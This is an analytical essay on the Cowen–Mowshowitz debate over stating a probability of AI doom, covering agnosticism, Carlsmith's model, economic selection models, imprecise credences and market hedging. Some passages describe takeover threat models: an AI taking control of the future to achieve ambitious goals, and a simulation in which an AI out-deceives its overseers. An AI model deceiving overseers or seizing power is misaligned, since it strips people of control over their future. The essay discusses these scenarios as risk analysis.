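# Tyler Cowen and Zvi Mowshowitz on whether to put a number on AI doom

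## What p(doom) means, and why Cowen answers with agnosticism

p(doom) is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It expresses a degree of belief, or credence. Insurers can check their estimates against thousands of past accidents, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI, so a p(doom) rests on argument and judgement. The encyclopedia entry *P(doom)* traces the term to AI researchers and the rationalist community, a loose network of people who write online about reasoning and probability. The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn of the risks. People use it for different outcomes, time spans and conditions, so two people who both answer "10%" may believe different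 things.

Tyler Cowen is an economics professor at George Mason University. He directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and co-founded the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, much of it about AI. Mowshowitz shares Cowen's enthusiasm for economic growth and dislike of most regulation, and would side with him about almost any technology other than AI.

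Their exchange began on 27 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, when Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution. Within days, Mowshowitz answered it paragraph by paragraph, and Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, accused Cowen of reasoning from "we cannot know" to "it will be fine". In May, the online magazine The Free Press republished Cowen's essay.

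### The argument of the essay

Cowen starts by observing that Americans alive today have, for most of their lives, had the physical safety that came with American dominance and seen no truly radical technological change. AI is ending that technological stability, and the war in Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan may end American dominance and the safety it brought. People who grew up under these conditions have no practice living through upheaval. Cowen therefore distrusts nearly all confident reactions to AI, whether hopeful or gloomy, and calls them "copes".

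Cowen supports his agnosticism mainly with history. He argues that nobody at the start of the printing press had any real idea what it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels and fire. People can forecast the short-term effects of such technologies, imperfectly, but he thinks nobody can forecast the medium or long term. He includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The press also helped bring about the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but Cowen thinks anyone replaying world history would still choose to have it.

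These examples are better evidence for modesty about forecasts than for any expectation about how AI will turn out. Yet Cowen makes a loose long-run forecast himself when he writes that the good from the coming technological change will "considerably outweigh the bad".

Cowen then offers an explanation of why intelligent people talk themselves into pessimism. Destroying is easier than creating, and easier to describe. A story in which everything ends needs only one step ("boom!"), while a story in which society holds together needs countless adjustments that people have not yet had to make and nobody can list in advance. So the longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the clearer the case for disaster will seem, whether or not disaster is likely. At some point, Cowen writes, one's inner Hayekian or Popperian has to step in. Friedrich Hayek held that social order draws on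 dispersed knowledge that no single mind possesses. Karl Popper held that nobody can predict the course of history, since it depends on knowledge people have yet to acquire.

This is probably the most interesting part of the essay, because Cowen challenges how people arrive at a p(doom). If long argument pushes the number up regardless of the truth, a high number partly reflects how much time its holder has spent on the subject. But this is a psychological claim, and Cowen gives no data for it. It also doesn't refute the arguments themselves, since a biased process can still lead to a true belief.

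Cowen therefore concludes, "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He declines to argue with forecasters of doom on their own terms and offers no probability of his own. He writes that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility", like every other future people might try to imagine.

That reasoning depends heavily on the word "specific". Any future described in enough detail is improbable, including the pleasant ones. But existential catastrophe is a class of futures, and a class can be likely even when each of its members is unlikely. Mowshowitz and Alexander both attack the reasoning on this point. On a more charitable reading, Cowen is saying that nobody knows how large the class is, and that giving a number would only hide this.

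### Why agnosticism leads to going ahead

Cowen considers the objection that radical uncertainty is a reason to stop developing AI, just as you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that stopping wouldn't keep us safe, because the calm of recent decades is ending with or without AI. We should therefore compare the ways it could end and ask whether "we at least get something for our trouble". In his view, AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He thinks a pause would hand the problem to China, since he sees no prospect of an international agreement in a world that cannot revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He also doubts that a civilisation too timid to face more intelligence would survive for long.

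This second argument does not need the first. Cowen had already made it, without appealing to agnosticism, in a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces part of the talk. He said he could "see the case for just stopping it" if somebody had a magic wand that worked on the whole world. Nobody has one, he argued, so the real choice is whether the United States or China comes first.

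In the same talk he was more pessimistic about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, than many people who work on it. He reasoned that if AI is powerful enough to destroy everything, the least safe system matters most. Aligning 97% of systems would be a phenomenal achievement, but the remaining 3% could still reproduce and take over. He suspected that people preoccupied with alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the ways it could do harm. By the following March he was supporting "constructive work" on alignment, some of which he had paid for through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

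The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later asked Cowen, in an interview from around the start of 2024, what would have to be different for him to share the doomers' outlook. Cowen said that either international cooperation would have to be a real possibility or other countries would have to be unable to make progress on AI. Both conditions concern what governments can do, not the probability of catastrophe. He said the doomers picture little people facing a monster that keeps growing, whereas he starts from a decentralised world of competing powers, where nobody can "wake up in the morning and legislate safety" and any safety so far has come from dominant and fairly benevolent states. He added that this might make him more pessimistic than they are.

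So for Cowen, the size of p(doom) matters little in deciding whether to build AI. It would still matter in deciding how to build it, such as how much of a lead over China is worth giving up for an extra year of testing. Cowen does not discuss that question in the essay.

### Roots in *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen had worked out much of this before large language models existed. In his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he asks how anyone can choose well when the consequences of every act are unknowable. He explained the problem to Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Stopping at a traffic light changes the timing of other people's days and therefore which children they conceive, which may determine whether a Hitler is born. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have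 to ask whether this makes their doctrine incoherent.

Cowen proposes pursuing a goal whose expected value is large enough to stand above this "froth" of uncertainty. He argues that the well-being of future people counts as much as that of people alive today, which makes economic growth enormously valuable because it compounds. An economy that grows at 2% a year is about seven times its original size after a century, and at 2.5% it is about twelve times. He concludes that we should maximise the rate of sustainable growth within the limits set by human rights, and stick to that rule instead of reconsidering it case by case.

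Applied to AI, the rule favours going ahead, which explains why Cowen treats delay as harmful in itself. But the rule also requires growth to be sustainable, so growth that ends in collapse fails the test. Cowen told Wiblin that earlier drafts of the book had contained much more on existential risk, which he cut because other authors had covered it, not because he had changed his mind. He also conceded that if civilisation has a serious chance of ending quite soon, there is no long future to grow in, and maximising growth is no longer the right guide. Using his framework therefore requires at least a rough judgement that the near-term risk is not too high.

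In the interview, Cowen also used agnosticism to argue for caution. When Wiblin asked about genetic engineering that could redesign human motivation, Cowen replied that most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". He said that since civilisation was on an acceptable course, a disruption possibly bigger than nuclear weapons was probably a reason for more worry than cheering. In 2023 a comparable uncertainty about AI led him to say "we should take the plunge". His baseline had changed, because in 2018 he was comparing a new technology with a tolerable path that might continue, whereas in 2023 he thought that path was finished. His 2023 conclusion therefore depends more on the claim that stasis is ending than on agnosticism, and that claim is also a prediction.

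But he was consistently skeptical that technology could be controlled. He doubted that regulators could allow the good uses of genetic engineering and prevent the bad ones, because parents would go abroad or to a black market. He also compared trying to halt technological civilisation to slamming on the brakes of a car, which would then careen off a cliff.

### The demand for a model

About a week after the essay, Cowen moved from refusing the debate to setting terms for it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued in a paper that natural selection among competing AI systems would favour the AIs over humans, and had given a p(doom) above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen called Hendrycks a serious person but said he did not understand why he found the argument so strong. Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology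 and economics are both full of formal models. He asked why not build one for AI, and why "leap to such extreme conclusions in the meantime?"

He pressed the point in May on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. The episode description, which Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, adds the political complaint that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state for the sake of a risk that is far from certain. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. There are many models for COVID and climate change, which people can inspect, dispute and test against data. For AI, he said, after some twenty years of discussion, "there isn't a single model done". Instead he found long online essays that stack one argument on another and raise anxiety.

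Somebody posted Cowen's remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. Readers there and on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, thought he had overlooked a fair amount. Some named quantitative work by Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson, David Roodman and Robin Hanson. Those are real models with explicit parameters, but they deal with when advanced AI arrives and how fast it then changes the economy, and do not describe a catastrophe.

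Closer to the request is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument into six steps and gives each a probability on the condition that the earlier ones hold. By 2070, Carlsmith estimated:

1. building AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable (65%);
2. people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
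3. it is much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%);
4. some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage (65%);
5. this grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
6. the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

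This meets part of Cowen's demand, because the assumptions are stated explicitly and a critic can say which one is wrong. But every input is a credence, so the result is one too, and it is sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the two 40% entries raises it to about 20%. No one has tested the result against data, as epidemiologists can test a forecast of infections.

The writer Rohit Krishnan had proposed something similar in December 2022, modelled on the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) recounts that Krishnan multiplied nine factors and assumed they were independent. Nine factors of 0.9 multiply to 39%, and nine of 0.5 to 0.2%. If the factors tend to occur together, as they may well do, treating them as independent makes the answer too low.

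Commenters also suggested Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a project that maps the argument as a network of causal steps. Users can enter expert estimates or the results of more detailed models. One commenter defended this mixture of methods by comparing it with nuclear war, arguing that physicists can model fission exactly but nobody has an equation for whether a country's leaders will decide to build a bomb, and people don't conclude that the danger is imaginary. That seems a fair reply to a demand for mathematics at every step, but a weaker reply to the demand for testing.

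The prediction site Manifold opened a market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge, by 15 October 2023, that an actual mathematical model of the risk existed. One participant in the forum discussion built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once the AI becomes better at deceiving humans than they are at overseeing it. The participant said Cowen looked at the simulation and agreed with their own view that it was cool but not actual evidence.

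Economists came closer to what Cowen had asked for. In October 2023 his blog presented a new paper under the heading *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the paper, Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2024) study profit-seeking firms that use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. Machines that divert output towards making more machines can then emerge and displace those that serve efficient production. When AI systems are not perfectly transparent, these self-promoting machines make every efficient allocation unstable, and the only stable competitive equilibrium cuts consumption to "catastrophic levels".

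This is a formal model, in the language of Cowen's own discipline, of roughly the process Hendrycks had described in words. In the model, consumption collapses if AI is opaque in the relevant way and firms compete as assumed. Such a model can discipline a guess about p(doom), but someone still has to judge how likely it is that the world resembles the model. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, sort the scenarios from extinction to abundance and assess the risks and economic results of each, and they too describe the probabilities as highly uncertain.

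*Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, is more hopeful about selection. It describes the selection pressures on AI models as "relatively benign", with a major caveat about armies. A military buyer may favour models that are good at killing, but it will also want extreme obedience, so the danger comes from evil or badly mistaken humans giving the orders.

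### The numbers Cowen does give

Cowen has described the risk of AI catastrophe in words rather than percentages. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* reprints part of an interview from before GPT-4's release in which he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. He argued that it was a predictive language model that did not think and could not act on the physical world in the necessary way. By 27 March 2023 he was calling the risk a "distant possibility". Around the start of 2024 he told Patel that he thought the risk that everyone dies was "quite low". The Patel interview does include a "seat of the pants estimate" of two to five percent, but that is Cowen's figure for the share of the gains from innovation that innovators keep.

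Cowen was referring only to extinction when he said "quite low". In the same answer he called it "quite a high risk" that humanity falls back into something like the medieval Balkans, with a much smaller population, and said this was probably the default with or without AI. He had in mind cheap energy, which would let people destroy cities cheaply, and he allowed that AI could bring it sooner.

He has put figures on that pessimism. In the 2018 interview with Wiblin he gave at least a 10% chance that within a thousand years the world returns to a much poorer and more violent stage, and called the chance that humans and any successor species disappear within a century "extremely small". He put the chance that two countries exchange nuclear weapons within thirty years at "easily, say, 5 percent", immediately after remarking that such a thing had never happened. He was therefore willing to give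 a number for an event without precedent. Perhaps he would reply that war, unlike machines more intelligent than people, has a long record to reason from.

He also forecasts the economic effects of AI. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), his guess, a word he stressed, was that advanced AI would add between a quarter and a half of a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. He drew an analogy with the development of Korea, China and India, which brought a vast amount of human intelligence into the world economy without lifting American growth above its 1960s rate. Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) adds that the least productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of an economy, and that much of government and of the industries it subsidises will be slow to adopt AI or use it well. At a conference in New York on 21 May 2026,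 he still expected human bottlenecks to limit the gain to about half a point, the top of his 2023 range, which would raise growth from roughly 2% to 2.5%, according to the video description quoted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

These forecasts rest on analogy and judgement, much as a p(doom) does, and Cowen published the first of them without waiting for a formal model. Unlike someone who gives a p(doom), he will find out fairly soon if he is wrong, because statistical agencies publish growth figures every quarter. But his central guess of 2.5% describes the course he thinks most likely, and it is compatible with either a 1% or a 20% chance of catastrophe.

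## Mowshowitz's case for stating the probability

Mowshowitz read Cowen's essay as *Stubborn Attachments* applied to AI. He would accept that reasoning even for GPT-4, whose direct risks he called fully acceptable, but rejects it for AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence. He argued that earlier inventions were tools, and that humans, as the most capable agents around, decided what to do with them.

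### Broad forecasts and specific scenarios

Cowen had written that all specific scenarios are unlikely, and Mowshowitz asked what counts as specific. Someone who watched humans master fire could have guessed that they would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value, even though nobody could have foreseen steam engines. Mowshowitz cites the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods deny humans fire for fear of being displaced, as a sign that the ancients found such a forecast reasonable. Hindsight probably makes these broad forecasts look easier than they were, but they can be right even when the details are unpredictable.

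Mowshowitz intends his AI forecast to be broad in this way. Suppose people build something that is smarter than they are, works faster and can copy itself. Somebody will give it an ambitious goal, he argues, since developers were already turning GPT models into agents in March 2023. The most reliable way to achieve most ambitious goals is to take control of the future, so a system that can do that will. Unless something goes very right, what humans value will not survive. Mowshowitz wrote that "none of this requires complex detailed prediction."

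Mowshowitz thinks a good future requires particular things to go right, because the Earth suits humans only while human intelligence shapes it. Cowen, by contrast, expects the world to muddle through unless a particular disaster strikes. Mowshowitz also rejected Cowen's explanation that people become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than adjustment. He said he almost never hears worried people rely on that reasoning, and that they are more swayed by how hard it is to ensure that nobody, anywhere, builds a dangerous system.

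I think the argument is less robust than he makes it sound, since it has few steps but each of them can fail.

An AI might not pursue goals so single-mindedly, it might be unable to take control, or its developers might give it acceptable goals. Readers of Mowshowitz's newsletter also objected that dolphins have not driven shrimp to extinction and monkeys did not wipe out lions. Other readers answered that a species has to pass a threshold of intelligence before it can eradicate another, and that humans have passed it. That may be right, but then the rule that more capable agents take over is based largely on one species.

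### "Undefined and therefore almost zero"

Mowshowitz also objected to Cowen's remark that every imaginable future is distant. He replied that nobody can divide futures into classes however they like and still call them all equally distant, because "none of this is probability". He argued that either humans will control their future a century from now or they won't, and those two possibilities can't both be distant.

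Mowshowitz then took up Cowen's image of the plane, saying he would not board one that he was only 90% confident would land safely. If someone told him that everybody would have to board some plane eventually, he would work on airplane safety. On China, he offered numbers that he expressly did not endorse: a 50% chance that everyone dies if America quickly builds AGI (AI that matches humans across the board), and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. In that case, he wrote, going ahead might be right, but people should do so "with heavy hearts" and should not "pretend the 50% risk is undefined and therefore almost zero."

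Mowshowitz accepts that Cowen's policy could be correct even if p(doom) is 50%. He objects to treating the lack of an estimate as a low estimate. In this reply, he doesn't claim that Cowen is hiding a private estimate.

Mowshowitz ends by naming five disagreements:

1. **Particular scenarios.** He gives much more credence than Cowen to rapid catastrophes, such as an AI that improves itself and wins before anyone notices a conflict.
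2. **The remaining futures.** He expects most other outcomes of sufficiently powerful AI to be existentially bad too.
3. **Prediction.** He thinks people can say useful things about the future beyond the short term.
4. **Inevitability.** He does not accept that cooperation with China is hopeless, and thinks that assuming so makes the race faster and less safe.
5. **The end of stasis.** He thinks the internet and Covid had already brought rapid change, and doubts that his physical safety depends on American dominance.

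If the two men agreed on p(doom), they could still disagree about China and about whether the calm was ending.

### Mowshowitz's own number

Although Mowshowitz wants the risk stated, he was vague about his own figure in March 2023. He described the chance of death on the current path as "Not 99%+ definitely", but too high to call a distant possibility. That could mean anything from perhaps 10% to the high nineties. One reader called the assessment "entirely vibes-based".

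YesPress' profile *Zvi Mowshowitz*, which has figures up to April 2026, puts his estimate at 60–70% and describes it as one he updates regularly. The profile gives no source for the estimate, which covers "catastrophic or existential outcomes", a broader category than existential catastrophe. The range fits his softened version of Yudkowsky's slogan, that everyone probably dies if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions like the present ones. But that "probably" is conditional on somebody building it. Someone who put the conditional probability at 75%, and the chance of superintelligence being built under such conditions at 80%, would get a 60% chance of everyone dying this way.

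His recent newsletters show his attitude more clearly than his probability. In *AI #196*, at Thanksgiving, Mowshowitz (2026) was thankful "that we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that without a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. Someone with a p(doom) of either 20% or 60% could have written both sentences.

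Reluctance to give a number also doesn't imply optimism. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports that Yudkowsky spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom). He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. That question might work better on Cowen, whose main objection is that no such policy is available.

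### Alexander's "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Scott Alexander named the mistake that Mowshowitz was describing, and in Astral Codex Ten he tested Cowen's reasoning on an imaginary case. Astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that there was no need to worry. Alexander then looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and considered three.

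Cowen might mean that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should stay close to that low base rate. Alexander answered that the result depends on the reference class. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, he said, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second claim is loose, since an ancestor that evolves into its descendant hasn't been killed by it, but Alexander only needed to show that choosing one reference class over another requires an argument.

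Alternatively, Cowen might mean that there are so many possible futures that each one is improbable. The aliens could be traders, missionaries or scientists, and "they kill all humans" is only one of a hundred possibilities someone could list. Alexander objected that these possibilities are not equally likely or equally detailed. For example, aliens who want to study us are more likely than aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years.

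Or Cowen might be treating the probability of an unproven danger as zero. Alexander compared this with doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

The reading about many possible futures is closest to what Cowen wrote. But Alexander does not address Cowen's arguments about China and the end of stasis, so his charge is a stronger objection to the phrase "distant possibility" than to the advice to take the plunge.

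Alexander then said that he had thought about the question a lot and put the risk at 33%, and asked, "What's Tyler's?" A "distant possibility" could mean 33%, or 1%, or no particular number. He suspected that Cowen wanted to "launder his bad argument" through a phrase that sounds modest but also discourages worry. Alexander was accusing Cowen of concealing something by declining to answer, which goes further than Mowshowitz's complaint. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the same metaphor against people who do give numbers. The subtitle of their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* refers to speculation that "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

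Alexander, for example, uses his own figure of 33% for two different outcomes. Early in the essay it is his chance of "existential risk from AI", and near the end it is his chance that AI will cause human extinction. Extinction alone leaves out the futures in which people survive but lack control.

### Why counting futures doesn't give a probability

Suppose someone knows nothing about how AI will turn out and spreads their belief evenly over the possibilities, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. Their p(doom) then depends on how they list the possibilities, even though changing the list teaches them nothing about AI. If they list a hundred futures and one is catastrophic, p(doom) is 1%. If they list only "doom" and "no doom", it is 50%. If they list extinction, survival without control and survival with control, the two bad futures add up to 67%.

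This means we can't infer a low risk from "all the possibilities are distant". It also refutes a rule Alexander proposes near the end of his essay, that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement ("are bloxors greeblic?") should give it a 50% probability, and that anyone with a different estimate must present a specific case. If we apply the rule separately to extinction, survival without control and survival with control, the probabilities add up to 150%. Alexander could reply that we aren't totally uncertain, because we know that only one of these futures can happen. But then we are never totally uncertain about AI, and the rule can't help us estimate p(doom). Alexander is still right that any estimate needs a supporting case, and that includes "distant".

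One passage by Mowshowitz has the same problem. He wrote that a true agnostic should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds, and notice how few contain anything humans value. But AI companies train minds rather than drawing them at random, and the dispute is about whether training will give those minds acceptable goals. His argument about goals and control is better because it at least describes how a catastrophe would happen.

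A reader of his reply suggested that if we are radically uncertain, optimists should become more pessimistic and extreme pessimists like Yudkowsky should become more optimistic. That seems right, though it leaves open how far each group should move.

### Later exchanges

Mowshowitz returned to the subject in early 2024, in long notes on Cowen's interview with Patel. He thought Cowen was excellent on a world in which AI stalls near human ability, but inconsistent about AI that goes further. Cowen wanted America to establish dominance in AI for safety, yet found decades of 10% annual economic growth implausible. Mowshowitz could not see how AI could be powerful enough to decide who dominates the world and still have so little effect on the economy. He also noted that such dominance would require tight control over who has the most capable models, which is hard to reconcile with Cowen's picture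 of a decentralised economy of AIs trading with each other.

Mowshowitz also gives his clearest reason for wanting a number in the notes. When Cowen criticised people who say we should not risk everything we have for AI, Mowshowitz answered, "let's talk price". He accepted that if the existential risk were low enough, the benefits of AI, including its help against other dangers, would outweigh it. On that view, the two disagree about an amount, and they can't make progress until each gives a rough figure. But he had no formal model to offer. He said he would gladly model what happens when competing AIs take over economic activity, as Cowen often asks, but didn't see how to do so without assuming the conclusion.

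By 2026 Mowshowitz was using unpredictability as an argument for caution. In December, he warned that AI would gain capabilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", and that anyone with a fixed list of what it can do is reasoning from a bad premise. Cowen could agree with all of this. In *Pick Your Poison*, a mid-year interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz discussed why modest prudence may not be enough and weighed the dangers of one dominant AI against the dangers of many competing ones.

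### What advice implies about the risk

Cowen gives no probability, but a reader might try to infer one from his advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone values going ahead now instead of after a delay at 1 unit, and counts the loss of humanity's future as a loss of 200 units. If delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*, waiting gains 200 × *d* units and gives up 1. Going ahead is therefore better whenever *d* is below 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points.

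| Risk if we go ahead | Risk if we delay | Value of the change in risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.8% | +0.4 | Go ahead |
| 2% | 1% | +2 | Delay |
| 0.4% | 0% | +0.8 | Go ahead |
| 50% | 75% | −50 | Go ahead |

Someone who advises going ahead must therefore think delay wouldn't help much, but they could have any p(doom). A person with a p(doom) of 60% should still go ahead if waiting would achieve almost nothing, and a person at 2% should wait if waiting would halve the risk. A very low p(doom) is enough to justify going ahead, because delay can't remove more risk than there is, but it isn't necessary. The last row, which uses Mowshowitz's invented figures for America and China, is the kind of case Cowen has in mind when he warns of a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.

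In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* (2024), Rob Wiblin asked Mowshowitz for the best case that slowing AI development gains little. Mowshowitz said that a large lead for the most responsible labs could make a dangerous race less likely. He also offered the argument that the time it takes to develop AGI has almost no effect on its safety, but added, "I don't believe that, but I think you could believe that."

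The same arithmetic applies to people who recommend caution. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety without knowing how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. If 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, the benefit is the same whether the risk falls from 1% to 0.9% or from 60% to 59.9%. But the size of the reduction is also a guess, and perhaps a harder one than p(doom), because it requires estimating the risk both with and without the mathematicians' work.

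Cowen's advice therefore depends on an estimate of what delay would do. By his own ethics, future people count as much as present ones, so the loss of the future should weigh far more than 200 times as much as the harm from a short delay. If it weighs 10,000 times as much, going ahead makes sense only if delay would cut the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. It is hard to be sure the effect is that small while holding that nobody can foresee the long-run results of AI. Cowen could answer that an agnostic should expect delay to do as much harm as good, but that is another even split over possibilities, which ignorance alone doesn't justify.

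### Must a rational person have a single number?

Philosophers have argued for a century over whether a rational person needs one exact credence, or degree of belief, for each claim. Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, connected belief with betting. In the simplest version, your credence in a claim is the price you consider fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Prices that break the rules of probability expose you to a guaranteed loss. If you consider 20 cents fair for "doom" and 70 cents fair for "no doom", someone can buy both tickets from you for 90 cents, and you will owe them $1 whatever happens, a loss of 10 cents.

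This argument assumes you have one price at which you would both buy and sell. You might instead buy the doom ticket for 5 cents or less, sell it for 40 cents or more, and do neither in between. If your other prices are consistent with these, nobody can offer you a set of bets that guarantees you a loss. Doom is also awkward to bet on, since nobody could collect after an extinction.

Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that such a gap can lead a person to refuse a certain gain. In his example, someone offers you two bets on a claim, one straight after the other, and you know both are coming. Bet A loses you $10 if the claim is true and wins you $15 if it is false. Bet B wins you $15 if it is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Taking both earns $5 for certain, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with one exact credence never has reason to refuse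 both, because A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. But a person whose credence runs from 10% to 80% may find neither bet clearly good and turn both down. Elga considered several rules that might prevent this and found none satisfactory.

The philosopher James Joyce defended imprecise probabilities in the same year. He argued that when evidence is thin or ambiguous, an exact credence expresses more information than anyone has. He represents a person's beliefs as a committee whose members each have exact probabilities, and the person definitely believes only what all the members agree on. For example, the members might all think doom is less likely than not but disagree about whether its probability is 5% or 40%. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied to Elga in 2014 that his requirements are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can still make reasonable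 sequences of choices.

Bradley's article on imprecise probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a problem for radical agnosticism. Someone whose probability range runs from 0 to 1 may be unable to learn. However much evidence arrives, some of the probability functions behind that range will barely change, so the range stays as wide as before. An agnostic about AI who wants to learn from accidents, or from years without them, has to start with a narrower range.

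Cowen could therefore decline to give a single number and still be rational, and some arguments for precaution don't require one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires only a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. But an imprecise credence still has an upper end. Someone who allows anything from 1% to 60% can't call catastrophe a distant possibility, because that would rule out the higher figures, and they would need a reason to do so.

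## Cowen's alternative test: what worried people do with their money

Cowen would rather look at people's investments than ask for their p(doom). He argues that people who expect an AI catastrophe should own something that gains value when stock markets fall, and that if they don't, they probably don't believe their own forecasts.

The most direct way to profit from a fall is a short position. An investor borrows a share, sells it for $100, and later buys it back to return it. They make $40 if the price has dropped to $60 but lose $200 if it has risen to $300, and the possible loss has no limit. A put option is safer. The buyer pays a fee, called the premium, for the right to sell a share or an index at a set price until a set date, and can lose no more than that fee. Traders call a put "out of the money" when its set price is below today's price. Puts far out of the money are cheap because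 they pay only in a crash.

In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen listed ten bad answers he hears when he asks worried people whether they have thought about shorting the market. They say they don't want to gamble, they don't know when the world will end, they have already made money on the chipmaker Nvidia, or money will be useless anyway. He called these answers "first-order wrong" and said people use them to dismiss the question, though better defences may exist. He mostly left readers to work out the errors, but said that a short position is a hedge rather than a gamble for someone with such views.

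Cowen also treats market prices as evidence about the risk itself, and thinks they offer "zero support" for predictions of doom. This is a claim about what investors in general believe, and it could be true even if worried people are sincere.

By August 2026 he had a more definite proposal. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts and staying long (owning shares) with the rest of the portfolio. Buyers who turn out to be wrong can "consider it a mistaken insurance policy". He thinks investors should almost never bet more on a fall than on a rise, and this plan doesn't require it. If worried people still won't buy the puts, he suspects they sense deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

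### Would there be time to collect?

One objection is that nobody can spend money after extinction. Cowen replies that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, go through a period of visible trouble first. Investors who hold puts can sell them then, because puts gain value as soon as other investors get scared. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, on Marginal Revolution (2024), he suggested sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years before extinction.

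Someone on Twitter objected that AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans started to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replied that the objector was a human and already worried. If evidence of danger will build up, other people, including investors, will notice it too. If it won't, he asks why the objector is so confident now. He had argued in 2024 that anyone who expects no market fall in advance is predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. He concedes that this position isn't strictly self-contradictory.

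This is a good challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but a weaker one to someone who puts the chance at 10%. That person may expect many more people to become worried without expecting share prices to fall. An investor who believes that AI might kill everyone can still want shares in the companies building it, because those shares could be worth a great deal if the investor survives.

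Investors sometimes react to a frightening story about AI. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a fictional dispatch from June 2028, in which American unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 had fallen 38% from its high. Westenberg, in *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, reports that IBM fell 13% and that software and payments companies lost over $200 billion of market value in a single day. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #157*, wrote that most of the affected stocks, apart from credit card companies, seemed to have recovered. The fall supports Cowen's view that investors can become frightened in advance, though the story was about an economic crisis rather than AI doom, and anyone who wanted to profit from the fall had to sell quickly.

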